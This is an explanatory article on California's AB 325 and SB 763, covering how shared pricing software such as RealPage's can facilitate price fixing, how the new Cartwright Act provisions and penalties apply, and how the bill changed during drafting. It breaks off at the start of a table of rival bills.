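# California's AB 325 and the Ban on Common Pricing Algorithms

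## Price fixing, California's antitrust law and pricing software

AB 325 is a California law about pricing software that rival businesses share. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust statute, which dates from 1907. Price fixing, an agreement among competitors on what to charge, was illegal in California long before companies sold software for setting rents or room rates. AB 325 adds bans on using shared pricing software as part of an agreement that restrains trade and on coercing others to adopt the software's prices. It also makes complaints under the Act easier to plead.

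### How pricing software works

A pricing algorithm is a set of rules for turning information into a price, such as "charge one dollar less than the cheapest rival." Commercial products do much more. The Justice Department's amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), which ten states joined, describes one in detail. RealPage is a Texas company that sells rent-setting software to landlords. The account that follows is the government's allegation, not a court's finding, because the Justice Department later proposed a settlement.

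RealPage's software uses records of signed leases, discounts, renewals and rental applications from the client's own building and other landlords' buildings. A few times a year, RealPage trains a statistical model on millions of these records to estimate how supply and demand for flats behave. Every night, the software applies the model to each client's building and forecasts how many flats will fall vacant and how many applications will arrive. If actual leasing differs from the forecast, the software recommends a new rent. It decides how far to move the rent by estimating a demand curve, which gives the number of leases the building would win or lose at each possible rent. If the curve shows ten leases at $2,000 and nine at $2,100, and the landlord needs only nine, the software can recommend $2,100. In the morning, a property manager accepts the recommendation, keeps the previous day's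 rent or sets a different one.

A landlord could do most of this with its own records, but information about rivals' prices, sales or terms (competitor data) makes the forecast more accurate. Some of it is nonpublic data, which rivals would normally keep private. For example, a listings website publicly shows the advertised rent, but not the rent a tenant actually agreed to once a free month is counted.

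The manager's final decision on price matters. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm? (2025)* reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of participants competed as sellers and could adopt an algorithm that started at the collusive price. When both sellers let it set their prices, the market stayed at the monopoly price and each earned an average of 120 a round, compared with about 50 when neither used it. In another version, the algorithm only recommended prices. Sellers then earned about 69 each when both adopted it and 70 when neither did, because people did not follow the advice consistently. The experimenters supplied an algorithm that colluded, so the result is not evidence of what commercial products do. It does suggest that recommendations people feel free to ignore are a weak way to keep prices high.

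### Why sellers gain from coordinating

Take two landlords, A and B, with 100 similar flats each. If both charge $2,000 a month, each fills 95. If both charge $2,200, some tenants leave the area or share, and each fills 90. If only one charges $2,200, it fills 75, while the cheaper building fills completely. Their monthly takings are:

| | B charges $2,000 | B charges $2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $2,000 | A $190,000; B $190,000 | A $200,000; B $165,000 |
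| A charges $2,200 | A $165,000; B $200,000 | A $198,000; B $198,000 |

A collects more rent by charging $2,000, whatever B charges. If B charges $2,000, A collects $190,000 rather than the $165,000 it would get at $2,200. If B charges $2,200, A collects $200,000 rather than $198,000. The same is true for B, so both charge $2,000, even though each would collect more if both charged $2,200. Tenants benefit, because at the higher rent 180 households would each pay $200 more and ten more flats would be empty.

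Undercutting a rival who charges $2,200 gains a landlord only $2,000 a month, but being alone at $2,200 costs it $25,000 a month. Rents stay down here mostly because each landlord fears that the other will not follow it to $2,200, so anything that removes this fear is valuable to both. A promise to each other would remove it, and experience might too. Landlords set rents month after month, and if B answers A's cut by going back to $2,000 permanently, A gains $2,000 once and then loses $8,000 every month. Two landlords who understand this and can see each other's rents may stay at $2,200 without ever communicating.

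### Why the law forbids agreements and not similar prices

Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, described an example of that silent kind of coordination in a 2017 speech, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* She imagined a desert town in 1970 with three petrol stations and no other fuel for 150 miles. Every Monday at six, one owner raises his posted price by five cents, then lowers it again at ten. Eventually the other two may match the higher price and keep it. Nobody has broken antitrust law, because each owner decided alone based on what he could see.

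Ohlhausen's reason is that courts have no workable way to forbid station owners from matching each other's prices without an agreement. A judge cannot sensibly order an owner to set his price as though he had not seen the sign across the road, and a judge who tried would end up regulating the price of gasoline. Drivers pay the extra five cents whether the owners conspired or merely watched each other, and a federal appeals court that Ohlhausen cited conceded that such pricing is undesirable, though the law allows it.

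Software lets sellers watch one another's prices easily and continuously, which could make this gap in the law more harmful, but Ohlhausen was not worried. She argued that if the owners bought binoculars to read one another's signs, coordination would become easier, but nobody would ban binoculars. She also thought that silent coordination usually fails, because it needs a uniform product, few sellers, frequent small sales and prices that everyone can see, and because a secret discount can undo it. An express agreement is the "glue" that holds prices up where those conditions are missing.

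That second argument can also support concern about services that pool rent data. Apartments differ from one another, tenants sign for a year at a time, and landlords grant discounts in private, so by Ohlhausen's own criteria landlords should find it hard to coordinate just by watching each other. A service that pools the rents on signed leases gives them, or at least their software, much of the information that was hidden.

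The statutes also distinguish between agreeing on prices and watching a competitor's prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute of 1890, covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The Cartwright Act also requires a combination "by two or more persons", and a plaintiff has to allege that a conspiracy formed and operated, that the conspirators acted wrongfully under it, and that this caused damage. The COMPETE Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, extends the Cartwright Act to single firms that monopolise a market. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and according to Morrison Foerster's *California Redefines "Monopolization"* (2026), only the state Attorney General and district attorneys can enforce it. Two landlords who merely charge similar rents are not a monopoly, so the case against them still depends on whether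 they agreed.

### Horizontal, vertical and hub-and-spoke agreements

Horizontal agreements are between competitors, while vertical agreements are between firms at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop or a software vendor and its customer. Courts judge the two by different tests, so the distinction often decides a case.

Under the per se rule, horizontal price fixing is illegal once a plaintiff proves the agreement, and the defendants cannot argue that it did no harm. Most other agreements, including vertical ones under federal law, fall under the rule of reason, which requires a court to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. That usually takes expert evidence on the market's boundaries and the defendant's power in it. In *In re Cipro Cases I & II* (2015), about a drug maker that paid a rival to hold back a cheaper copy, the Supreme Court of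 California described the tests as points on a sliding scale. It recognised a "quick look" between the per se rule and the rule of reason, for restraints so plainly suspect that the defendant may have to justify them before the plaintiff has produced a full market study.

Some conspiracies have both horizontal and vertical parts. Lawyers picture such a conspiracy as a wheel. Each competitor is a spoke with its own agreement with the hub, and the rim is the agreement among the competitors. A Justice Department paper traces the idea to *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court case. A Texas cinema chain had sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight as addressees. Each distributor could see that the others had received the proposal and that it would work only if they all complied. The Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had spoken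 to one another.

In *In re Musical Instruments and Equipment Antitrust Litigation* (2015), guitar buyers sued Guitar Center, a retailer with nearly a third of American sales, and five manufacturers. Each manufacturer had adopted a minimum advertised price under pressure from the retailer, and the buyers said that the manufacturers had also agreed with one another to do so. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the federal appeals court that covers California, found the similar policies just as consistent with five firms separately giving in to a big customer. Without a rim, meaning an agreement among the manufacturers themselves, he wrote that the wheel was only a collection of vertical agreements, which courts judge under the rule of reason. Judge Harry Pregerson dissented because he thought the buyers had alleged enough to suggest a horizontal agreement.

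With shared pricing software, the vendor is the hub, the customers are the spokes and the licences are the vertical agreements. These are easy to prove, but the parties dispute whether there is a rim, meaning an agreement among the customers themselves.

That was a federal decision, and California's courts are free to depart from such decisions when they read the Cartwright Act, but mostly they have not. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 325* (2025) noted that they often look to Sherman Act cases for guidance, and the state's rule of reason itself came from federal law. There are exceptions, such as resale price maintenance, where a manufacturer dictates a shop's prices. Federal law moved minimum resale prices to the rule of reason in 2007, but a California appeals court has discussed keeping the per se rule. The legislature now wants more distance from federal law,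 and in the preamble to the COMPETE Act it calls federal interpretations "at most instructive". It is hard to tell how much that will change in a price-fixing case, since the two bodies of law have the same core.

### From complaint to trial, and who can sue

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff states its factual allegations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that those facts, even if true, would not be a violation. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, and any claims still unresolved go to trial.

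This order is a problem for price-fixing plaintiffs because any proof of an agreement is usually in the defendants' emails, which plaintiffs normally can't get until after the motion to dismiss. The guitar buyers had an advantage over most plaintiffs because the trial judge allowed them limited discovery into who had attended certain meetings and what they had said there. They questioned eight witnesses and rewrote their complaint, but still lost on a motion to dismiss. AB 325 changes what a Cartwright Act complaint must contain to survive that motion.

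Many public officials and private parties could already enforce the Act. The Attorney General and county district attorneys can bring civil or criminal cases, and the Attorney General can also sue for damages on behalf of the state's residents. A person who knowingly takes part in a conspiracy can face up to three years in prison. Anyone whose business or property is harmed can also sue for an injunction, attorney's fees and three times the loss (twice the loss under the original 1907 Act).

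Private plaintiffs include indirect purchasers, who bought from someone other than the price fixer. Federal law has barred most of them from suing for damages since the US Supreme Court's *Illinois Brick* decision of 1977. Business Law Today's *California's Antitrust Regulations Go Beyond Federal Protections* explains that the Court feared defendants would pay twice for one overcharge and judges would have to trace it through every layer of distribution. California's legislature opened state courts to indirect purchasers in 1978. In *Clayworth v. Pfizer* (2010), pharmacies that had bought through wholesalers accused drug manufacturers of fixing prices. The manufacturers won summary judgment by arguing that the pharmacies had passed any overcharge on to their customers and so had lost nothing. The Supreme Court of California reversed, holding that price fixers generally cannot use this defence.

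Trebling damages considerably increases what the landlords could owe. If A and B agree on $2,200 and keep to it for a year, together they take in $192,000 more than they would have at $2,000. Their 180 tenants overpay by $432,000, so trebled damages would be $1,296,000.

### A guy named Bob

Ohlhausen's speech also included a test for shared software that people still cite. In her example, competitors each give their confidential pricing strategy to the same outside vendor, which then programs its algorithm to maximise prices across the industry. The test is to replace "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect everyone's confidential plans and tell them all what to charge, Ohlhausen said, an algorithm probably may not either. She saw the arrangement as the old hub-and-spoke conspiracy with a computer at the hub.

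The test answers the excuse that a machine chose the price, but it is less useful for deciding whether the competitors agreed with one another. If they hired Bob together, or each signed up because the others had, a court could infer an agreement among them, much as in *Interstate Circuit*. But Bob may have sold his services to each of them separately, and they may never have asked who else was buying. When it considered AB 325, the Senate Judiciary Committee recognised that a user could in theory be fixing prices without realising it, and that without a conspiracy there would be no antitrust violation. The committee cited Ohlhausen as disagreeing, but her example starts with a group of competitors handing their pricing to a common agent, and she did not say what would follow if they had never agreed with one another to do so.

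Suppose A and B each license the same program without knowing that the other has done so, and both rents rise to $2,200. The tenants pay what a cartel would have charged. Their lawyer can show the court two separate contracts with a software company, and courts applying federal law assess each contract by the rule of reason.

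## What AB 325 prohibits and what a violation costs

AB 325 could help those tenants if their landlords' use of the program was part of an illegal agreement, or if somebody forced a landlord to accept the program's prices. Section 16729 of the Business and Professions Code covers both situations (California Legislature, *AB-325 Cartwright Act*, 2025). Governor Newsom signed AB 325 on 6 October 2025, together with a companion law, SB 763, that raises the penalties for every kind of Cartwright Act violation.

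### The two prohibitions

Clause (a) prohibits anyone from using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade "in violation of this chapter", meaning the Cartwright Act. The agreement can be a contract, a conspiracy or a combination "in the form of a trust". The Act defines a trust broadly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, two or more persons form one if they combine their capital, skill or acts to raise a price, limit production, prevent competition or pursue another listed purpose.

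Vendors, as well as their customers, can violate clause (a), because "distribute" includes selling, licensing or otherwise providing access to the algorithm. A vendor that owns no flats is still liable if it supplies the program as part of the landlords' illegal agreement.

Landlords A and B each signed a contract to license the program, without knowing about the other, but a contract alone doesn't bring them under clause (a). The contract has to restrain trade in a way that the Cartwright Act forbids, and each licence would normally still have to fail the rule of reason, so clause (a) does little to help the tenants' case.

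Clause (b) requires no agreement. A person who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm violates it by coercing another person to adopt a price or commercial term the algorithm recommended. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) points out that this allows liability even if the tool's users had no understanding with one another. Suppose the vendor threatens to cut off A's accounting system unless A charges the recommended $2,200. If a court regards that threat as coercion, nobody has to prove that B knew about it.

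As written, clause (b) applies even if the vendor coerces only one business. It also does not mention restraining trade, so a plaintiff may not have to prove harm to competition, although a private plaintiff would still have to show an injury to its business or property. Courts could require proof of harm to competition anyway, because the clause is part of an antitrust statute.

Two phrases in clause (b) are unclear. AB 325 does not define "coerces", so courts will have to decide how much pressure counts as coercion. The coerced price must also be for "the same or similar products or services", but the clause does not specify what they must be similar to. A software vendor that sells no competing product could escape liability if the comparison is to the coercer's own products, but is covered if the comparison is to the products of the tool's other users.

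Clause (c) preserves the rest of California's antitrust law, which AB 325 defines as the part of the code that contains the Cartwright Act. This stops a defendant from arguing that by banning two uses of shared algorithms, the legislature meant to permit all the others. If A and B fix their rents over the telephone, or with a tool that falls outside the new definition, the old prohibitions still apply.

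### What counts as a common pricing algorithm

Clause (d) contains the definitions. A common pricing algorithm has four elements, and a tool must have all of them.

A common pricing algorithm can be "any methodology", and computers and software are only examples. A spreadsheet or a printed formula that a trade association mails to its members would count. The method used by Ohlhausen's Bob would probably count too, if he worked out every client's price in the same way.

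A pricing algorithm is "common" under AB 325 only if at least two persons use it. "Person" includes corporations, firms, partnerships and associations, and the users need not be competitors. The law firm Pillsbury's examples of shared tools are a vendor's product with many customers, a module on an online platform and a tool used across a franchise network. A program that one company builds and uses alone falls outside the definition, even if it tracks rivals' prices constantly. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, says that businesses with their own proprietary tools "remain unaffected". The law is less clear for a company that operates through several subsidiaries, because each subsidiary may be a separate person.

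It is also hard to say when two firms are using the same methodology. Two petrol stations that each match the price posted across the road follow the same rule, so a court reading the law very literally could find a shared methodology. Legislators almost certainly did not intend that reading. The Senate Judiciary Committee, commenting on an earlier draft, described that draft's target as one algorithm making recommendations for several persons, and said the bill did not affect separate products that happened to use the same data. The Assembly staff likewise wrote of separate firms using "shared algorithms".

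Section 16729 excludes end consumers from its definition of "person," so a shopper who uses a price-comparison app is not liable under it. *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), from the office of Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, the Assemblymember who wrote the bill, promised "safe harbors" for small businesses as well as consumers who use these tools unknowingly. The enacted text exempts only end consumers. A small business that subscribes to pricing software is still covered, but it breaks the law only if it joins an illegal agreement or coerces someone.

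The algorithm must use "competitor data", another term that AB 325 does not define. The Assembly staff reasoned that public information counts because "even public data can enable collusion when processed similarly across competitors". So a program that only reads rivals' websites can meet the definition. Blended data is a harder case because, for example, the average rent in Oakland comes from competitors, but nobody can work out a single landlord's rent from it.

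A similar problem arises when a vendor trains a model on rivals' leases but afterwards gives it only the client's own records. DLA Piper's *Antitrust meets AI* (2025) treats competitor data in training as covered, just like data the program takes in while it runs. Some vendor will probably argue that AB 325 refers only to an algorithm that "uses" competitor data, whereas SB 295, another California bill of the same year, separately listed algorithms "trained with competitor data". DLA Piper's reading seems more natural, because a model that learned from rivals' leases depends on them every time it recommends a rent.

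The last element is an effect on a price or commercial term. Recommending one is enough, as is anything else that would "otherwise influence" it. Pillsbury thinks this phrase could cover default settings and design choices that move users towards similar prices. A monthly report of average room rates might qualify even if it contained no recommendations, since hotel managers buy such reports to help price their rooms.

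"Price" includes pay to employees and independent contractors. If two hospitals set nurses' wages with the same program, and the program uses data on what other hospitals pay, it can be a common pricing algorithm. The hospitals are buying labour, so they gain by keeping the price down, at the nurses' expense.

"Commercial term" includes the level of service, availability and output, among other things. Sheppard Mullin's *California Passes Broad Limits On "Common Pricing Algorithms"* (2025) gives lease length as another example. A program that advises landlords to leave apartments empty could therefore meet the definition even if it doesn't recommend a rent.

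The definition applies to every industry. On 21 November 2025, the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight warned gasoline companies in a letter, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), that the law might affect their business and pricing practices.

### Why a tool can meet the definition and be legal

Suppose two hardware shops on opposite sides of Fresno subscribe to a service that collects prices from the big chains' websites every night and suggests prices for hammers and paint. The service has all four elements of a common pricing algorithm. But neither the shops nor the service has violated section 16729 unless the subscriptions are part of an illegal agreement or someone coerces a shop into following the suggestions.

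The law firm Sheppard Mullin correctly states that sharing an algorithm is lawful without a conspiracy or coercion, but in the same list of takeaways it states without qualification that two businesses cannot use the same algorithm if it relies on competitor data. The second statement would turn the definition into a ban and make clauses (a) and (b) redundant.

The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies made a similar leap when they opposed the bill, predicting that it would effectively end price-comparison shopping, according to the California Assembly's staff. Their complaint that the bill's terms are vague is stronger. The Fresno shops can easily find out that they share a tool, but they can't be sure what a court would call coercion. One of them might need to know that if it is a large customer and presses the other to stop discounting.

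### Whether clause (a) adds anything

Lawyers who advise companies disagree about whether clause (a) prohibits anything that was legal before. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on ‘Coercive’ Uses of Algorithmic* (2025) reads it as confirming that long-illegal conduct stays illegal when an algorithm carries it out. Davis Polk lawyers Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith (2026) summarize it in *AB 325 and SB 763* as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". The Attorney General's office, the state's main enforcer, seems to agree with them. It supported the bill, but told legislators that price fixing was already illegal and that AB 325 "simply makes it clear" that doing it with a common pricing algorithm is just as illegal.

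Other lawyers expect clause (a) to have a larger effect. The law firm Paul, Weiss counts it as one of two new violations and emphasises how broad the definition is. WSGR wrote that Newsom had "expanded the scope" of the state's antitrust laws. The bill's official digest has nearly the same phrase, and Bloomberg Law's *California Expands Its Antitrust Law for Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reported that competitors who set prices with algorithms would be at greater risk.

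The words "in violation of this chapter" support the first group. They come directly after the reference to restraining trade, so they most naturally describe the agreement. A plaintiff must then prove that the algorithm was the means of carrying out an agreement the Cartwright Act forbids, and proof of that agreement would be enough to win without clause (a).

A plaintiff might instead argue that any contract that uses a common pricing algorithm to restrain trade violates "this chapter", because section 16729 is part of the chapter and clause (a) prohibits such a contract. This argument is circular because it uses clause (a) to establish the violation that clause (a) requires. It would also make the clause's last five words unnecessary.

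Paul, Weiss has a better argument, based on public data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a Sherman Act claim against hotels that had independently licensed the same pricing software, which did not share one hotel's confidential information with another. The firm contrasts that case with AB 325, which does not distinguish between public and nonpublic data. But that difference only affects whether the software is a common pricing algorithm. Under clause (a), the guests who sued would still have to show that the hotels' separate licences were agreements that illegally restrain trade, which they failed to show in *Gibson*.

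The digest is weak evidence too. Its sentence about expanding the scope of prohibited activities refers to the whole bill, and clause (b) alone is enough to make that sentence true. The digest's description of clause (a) omits "in violation of this chapter", so it does little to show what those words mean.

Another argument for the wider reading is that courts dislike treating a new provision as pointless. Clause (a) names distributors, which might seem to extend the Act to software vendors, but the Act's criminal section already covered anyone who aids or advises a conspiracy against trade, or who knowingly furnishes information to help carry it out. However, a legislature can pass a provision just to remove doubt, which is how the Attorney General's office described this one.

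So the narrower reading is probably right. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025) reports that a California court, ruling on the same issue under the older provisions, held that property owners did not violate the Cartwright Act merely by using the same algorithm. Clause (a) gives a later court no obvious reason to decide otherwise. More such cases may get past a motion to dismiss because AB 325's other section, 16756.1, eases the pleading standard, but that section does not change what defendants may do.

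Clause (a) could still come to prohibit more, because "this chapter" refers to whatever the Cartwright Act forbids at the time. The COMPETE Act will change what the Cartwright Act forbids in January 2027. Under the change, according to the bill-tracking site GovBuddy's *AB 1776* (2026), courts may not excuse harm to competition in one market because of benefits in another. If that makes some software licences harder to defend under the rule of reason, clause (a) will cover those licences without being amended. The COMPETE Act's rules on single firms will not widen clause (a), because it always requires an agreement.

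### What SB 763 changed

SB 763 took effect on the same day as AB 325 and applies to the whole Cartwright Act, including price fixing done without software. The amounts below come from its enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 763* (2025) reproduces.

| | Before 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum criminal fine for a corporation | $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |
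| Maximum criminal fine for an individual | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss if greater | $1 million, or twice the gain or loss if greater |
| Maximum prison term for an individual | Three years | Three years |
| Civil penalty under the Cartwright Act | None | Up to $1 million for each violation |

The Act defines any violation as a "conspiracy against trade", so a company that violates clause (b) by coercing a customer, even acting alone, has apparently committed a conspiracy. The legislature's digest supports this odd result, since it treats AB 325 as expanding a criminal law.

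Prosecutions have been rare. Pillsbury identifies the last one as *People v. Sherwin*, which reached an appeals court in 2000. Paula Blizzard, an assistant attorney general, said in 2024 that the state had not brought a criminal case in 25 years, "but that will change".

The civil penalty may therefore matter more. Only the Attorney General, a district attorney or lawyers they designate can seek it, and they don't need a criminal conviction. SB 763 sets a maximum penalty but no minimum. It lists seven factors for the court or jury to consider, including how long the misconduct lasted, whether it was wilful, the defendant's net worth and how much the defendant cooperated with the investigation. Penalties that the Attorney General wins go into the office's antitrust account, which could help pay for more cases, while penalties that a district attorney wins go to the county.

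Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sponsored SB 763, argued that corporations saw the old fines as a minor cost of doing business. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Conspiracy against trade* (2025) quotes his statement, which adds that 44 other states already had civil penalties in their antitrust laws. California could collect only $2,500 per violation, and only through the Unfair Competition Law, a separate statute against unlawful and unfair business practices.

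Bonta also wanted California's criminal penalties closer to those of the Sherman Act. The bill's opponents replied that the comparison was misleading because the Cartwright Act is broader, so the same penalty would apply to more conduct. The legislature partly gave way to the opponents. Paul, Weiss reports that earlier versions of the bill had a corporate fine of up to $100 million and prison terms of up to five years.

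SB 763 also makes remedies cumulative with one another and with those under other state laws. For the same conduct, a company can owe treble damages, a criminal fine, a civil penalty and the $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. WSGR warns that the Unfair Competition Law might also apply to an "unfair" use of a pricing tool that does not violate AB 325.

Private plaintiffs cannot collect the new civil penalty, but they can sue for treble damages under either clause of section 16729.

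### One landlord's exposure

Suppose a landlord with 2,000 flats agrees with its rivals to charge whatever a shared program recommends, and each of its tenants pays $50 a month too much for a year. The tenants lose $1.2 million. If a court counts one violation and holds the landlord responsible only for its own tenants' losses, the most it could owe is:

| | Before 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
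| Treble damages | $3,600,000 | $3,600,000 |
| Criminal fine | $2,400,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Cartwright Act civil penalty | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Unfair Competition Law civil penalty | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total | $6,002,500 | $10,602,500 |

The landlord would also have to pay the tenants' attorney's fees, and any manager who knowingly took part could face a separate fine and prison. If the state does not prosecute criminally, which is much more likely given its record, the total is $4,602,500.

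The higher criminal fine does not change the maximum for a large conspiracy. With 20,000 flats, the tenants' loss would be $12 million and the maximum fine twice that, or $24 million, both before and after SB 763. The new $6 million figure matters only when the gain or loss is below $3 million, or when prosecutors cannot prove its size.

The number of violations could matter far more. SB 763 has no rule for counting them, and Paul, Weiss notes that some California courts have found several violations in a single course of conduct, including cases where one act affected several victims. If the smaller landlord's flats were in ten buildings and a court counted each building as a violation, the maximum Cartwright Act civil penalty would be $10 million, or $2 billion if it instead counted each of the 2,000 tenants. A court that had to consider the landlord's net worth would be very unlikely to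 impose anything close to $2 billion, but a landlord negotiating a settlement can't be sure how a court would count.

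## The stricter bans California considered and New York adopted

The first draft of AB 325 banned some pricing software outright, whether or not there was an agreement to use it to fix prices. It would have put Landlords A and B, who licensed the same program without knowing about each other, at much greater legal risk. The legislature dropped that approach between January and September 2025. Ten days after Governor Newsom signed the final bill, New York adopted a ban like the one in the first draft, but for rented homes. A federal judge has since blocked part of New York's ban.

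### How the bill changed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), as Aguiar-Curry introduced it on 27 January 2025, would have prohibited anyone from using or distributing a pricing algorithm that used or was trained on nonpublic competitor data. The ban did not require competitors to share the algorithm, so a landlord who put its rivals' signed leases into its own spreadsheet would have violated it alone.

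The draft defined nonpublic data broadly to include averages, anonymised figures, and even prices on a public website if the site's terms of service prohibited their use. A shop that copied a rival's online prices could therefore have been using nonpublic data.

If the program had other users in the same market or a related one, a court that found a violation would also have presumed that the defendant had made an illegal agreement. A and B could have avoided this presumption only by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that they could not reasonably have known that the program used nonpublic data and had other users. That is a higher standard of proof than civil cases usually require. Their vendor could not have used this defence. The defence would have removed only the presumption, so A and B would still have violated the ban on nonpublic data.

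On 10 March the legislature removed the presumptions but widened the ban. The new text still prohibited algorithms that used nonpublic competitor data, but also shared algorithms that used any other data. Read literally, it barred two bakeries on the same street from pricing their bread with the same program, even if the program considered only the cost of flour. A bakery could avoid liability by proving, again with clear and convincing evidence, that it could not have known about the other user. The 9 April amendments kept both bans and this defence.

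The 24 April text dropped the distinction between public and nonpublic data and introduced the term "common pricing algorithm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised its definition as any process or rule that uses "the same or substantially similar data" to perform the same or a similar pricing function. The text would have barred vendors from supplying such an algorithm to two or more businesses with the intent that they use it to price similar products. It would also have barred customers from using the algorithm if they knew, or should have known, that someone else was using it for similar products. Neither violation would have required an agreement. Violators would have been jointly and severally liable, so a plaintiff could have collected the whole loss from any one of them. For example, a landlord with ten flats might have had to pay for the overcharges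 of every large landlord that used the program.

Under the text of 19 June, sharing a tool was no longer enough to violate the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, users violated it by using the algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, by coercing someone, or by using the algorithm when they knew or should have known that they were taking part in a "scheme to fix the price". A landlord who overlooked obvious signs of a scheme could have been liable without deciding to join it.

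The final text of 5 September removed the words "should know". It also replaced the definition based on similar data with the present one, which requires two or more persons to use the same methodology. The effect on A and B shows how far the bill moved:

| Text | What it prohibited | Would A and B have violated it? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Any pricing algorithm that used nonpublic competitor data | Yes, if the program used other landlords' private data |
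| 10 March | The same, plus shared algorithms that used other data | Yes, though with other data they could try to prove that they could not have known of each other |
| 24 April | Using a common algorithm despite knowing, or having reason to know, that others used it | Yes, if they should have realised that the vendor had other landlords as customers |
| 19 June | Using one in an illegal agreement, through coercion, or in a price-fixing scheme that the user should have noticed | Only if there was a scheme they should have noticed, or their licences were illegal agreements |
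| 5 September | Using one in an illegal agreement or through coercion | Only if their licences were illegal agreements |

The official explanations for these changes are incomplete. The Assembly's privacy committee called joint and several liability a "strong remedy" and saw it as a reason to keep the bill narrow. It suggested that Aguiar-Curry limit the bill to arrangements that courts had historically recognised as price fixing. By July she had promised the Senate Judiciary Committee that she would keep working on the definition so that it would not cover bespoke algorithms or ones that nobody used to fix prices. Assembly staff described the September amendments as clarifying when using or distributing an algorithm is illegal, but removing "should know" also meant that careless users who had joined no agreement would no longer be liable.

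The legislature also had a proposal that was stricter than the final text but narrower than the April one. It came from a group of experts advising the California Law Revision Commission, a state body that studies possible changes to the law. The group suggested treating competitors as acting together, as the Cartwright Act requires, if they knowingly use the same or similar pricing software and that software relies on nonpublic competitor information. It also suggested making it illegal per se for competitors to agree on a starting price, whatever they ended up charging. The enacted law contains neither rule. The first would have covered A and B if they had known about each other and about the private data.

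### The arguments for and against

Three advocacy groups sponsored AB 325: the American Economic Liberties Project, Economic Security California Action and TechEquity Action. By July 2025 more than 40 organisations supported it, including trade unions, consumer groups and campaigners for more housing. They argued that pricing software lets competitors coordinate without talking, which makes price fixing hard to detect, and that courts demand too much evidence at the start of a case. They also worried that small businesses might give up control of their prices to a vendor in return for promotions or market research they could not do without.

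The sponsors opposed an exception for public data because competitors can use any information to collude. They also exaggerated in claiming that courts were already willing to infer a price-fixing agreement from the use of these tools. Federal judges had dismissed two cases about hotel software in 2024, and an appeals court upheld one of those dismissals, *Gibson*, while AB 325 was still before the legislature. According to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*, the court would not infer an agreement from shared use alone, even if each hotel knew that its competitors had chosen the same software.

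Supporters of the April text promised "bright-line standards", and the text came close to providing them. A vendor could have checked its customer list to see whether it had a problem. Under the enacted law, the vendor has to work out whether its customers' arrangements amount to an illegal agreement, which is much harder. The sponsors got the easier pleading standard they wanted, which had been in the bill since the first draft, but they did not get a clear rule about the software itself.

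The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition. Its coalition included associations of insurers, hospitals, hotels, restaurants, retailers and technology companies. The California Apartment Association, which represents landlords, opposed the April text unless the legislature amended it, but was not on the Senate committee's July list of opponents.

The coalition thought the bill was unnecessary because existing law prohibited price fixing by any method. A 1992 case gives this argument some support. The Justice Department sued eight of the largest US airlines over a shared computer system for publishing fares. It alleged that they used the system to tell one another which fares they wanted, possibly costing passengers more than a billion dollars in four years. All eight settled or accepted a court order, without the government needing a special law on algorithms. But the airlines allegedly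 sent messages to one another, which A and B never did.

The coalition's argument about small firms was stronger. Large companies have a lot of data and can build their own pricing tools, while a small shop usually has to buy one that other shops also use. The April text would have banned the small shop's subscription but allowed the large company's in-house tool. The final text mostly resolves this objection, because firms may share a tool as long as there is no illegal agreement or coercion. A small firm may still avoid useful software because it cannot afford a lawyer to confirm that using it is legal, but the coalition's published arguments included no estimate of how many would.

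The final definition also drops the phrase "substantially similar data", which the coalition had opposed. Nearly every pricing program considers past prices, supply and demand, so the coalition warned that, under that wording, the law could treat two independently designed programs as a common algorithm even if they recommended different prices.

The legislature gave the coalition only part of what it wanted on coercion. The final text requires the coerced price to come from the algorithm, which the June text did not. The coalition also complained that "coerces" was not an antitrust concept and that it knew of no case in which a developer had forced anyone to accept a recommended price. The word stayed in the bill. The concept was not new, since the Senate Judiciary Committee pointed to a 1982 California decision in which a supplier's coercion of its distributors could supply the combination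 that antitrust law requires.

Some of the objections were out of date. The Assembly's analysis of the September text quoted the coalition's complaint that the definition of "nonpublic competitor data" was too vague, but the legislature had removed that term in April.

The Assembly's Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9 to 3, its Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee 10 to 2, and its Appropriations Committee 11 to 3. The full Assembly passed it 54 to 17, with eight members not voting. All these votes came before the Senate amended the bill, and the privacy committee considered the April text, which did not require an agreement. The Assembly then had to approve the Senate's changes by a majority before the bill could go to Newsom.

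### The rival bills

AB 325 had competition in the legislature. Senator Melissa Hurtado, who also wrote SB 763, had proposed a similar bill in 2024, SB 1154, which died in the Senate Judiciary Committee. In 2025 the legislature considered three others alongside AB 325:

| Bill | Author | What it would have done |
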